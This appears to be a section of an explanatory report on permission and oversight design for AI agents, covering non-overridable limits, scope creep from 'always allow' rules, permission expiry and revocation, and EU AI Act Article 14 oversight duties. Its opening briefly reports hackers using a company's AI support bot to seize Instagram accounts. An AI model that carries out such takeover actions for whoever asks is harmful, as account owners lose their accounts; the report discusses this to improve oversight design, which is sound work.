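Sometimes the user is the threat. Michael and Roesner point out that a customer service agent serves many people with conflicting goals, so one person's intent should not determine what it may do. They cite a 2026 report by journalist Brian Krebs about hackers who used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. Asking those hackers to confirm each step would not have protected the account owners.

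Users should not be able to switch off limits that protect other people. A team can configure its shared repository to reject any attempt to overwrite its history, no matter which developer's agent makes it. A lab can limit how many strangers its agent contacts in a day. These limits will sometimes block legitimate work, so an administrator or the affected person needs a way to grant exceptions.

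### When standing permissions should expire

Users who cannot get a prompt removed often grant a standing permission instead, and these permissions accumulate. Anthropic reported that the share of Claude Code users who had created an allow rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Wang and colleagues call this accumulation scope creep. Each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and they found only two products that supported any narrowing.

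Only 6 of the 21 research prototypes that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. In tests during May and June 2026, they also found no way to revoke folder access within Claude Cowork. New sessions started without access, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them.

How long a permission should last depends on what it allows. Permission to delete files should end with the task, since the next task may not involve deletion. Permission to read a project folder could expire once the user has not opened the project for a month, much as Android withdraws permissions from unused apps. Expiry after disuse causes few new prompts, because permissions in regular use never expire.

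Expiring unused permissions won't remove a dangerous one that the agent uses every day, such as permission to run any Python script. The lab would have to replace that permission with a narrower one or send those commands to automated review. Users should also be able to see all their standing permissions in one place and revoke any of them immediately, including during a session.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

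The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out EU requirements for human oversight that will apply only to "high-risk" AI. That category includes systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, and AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices. An agent that screened job applicants would probably fall within the first group, but an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both.

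Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias
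- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

Nothing in this list requires a prompt before every action. A provider could combine a sandbox, automated review and a reliable stop button, as long as people could still oversee the system effectively. A prompt that almost everyone approves without reading may not be enough, because the law requires effective oversight and specifically mentions overreliance. The article sets no minimum catch rate, but a provider that had measured its catch rate would have better evidence than one that could show only that a prompt existed.

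The oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the rights of people who never use the system. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the law requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An online copy of *Article 14* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for the products in Annex I.
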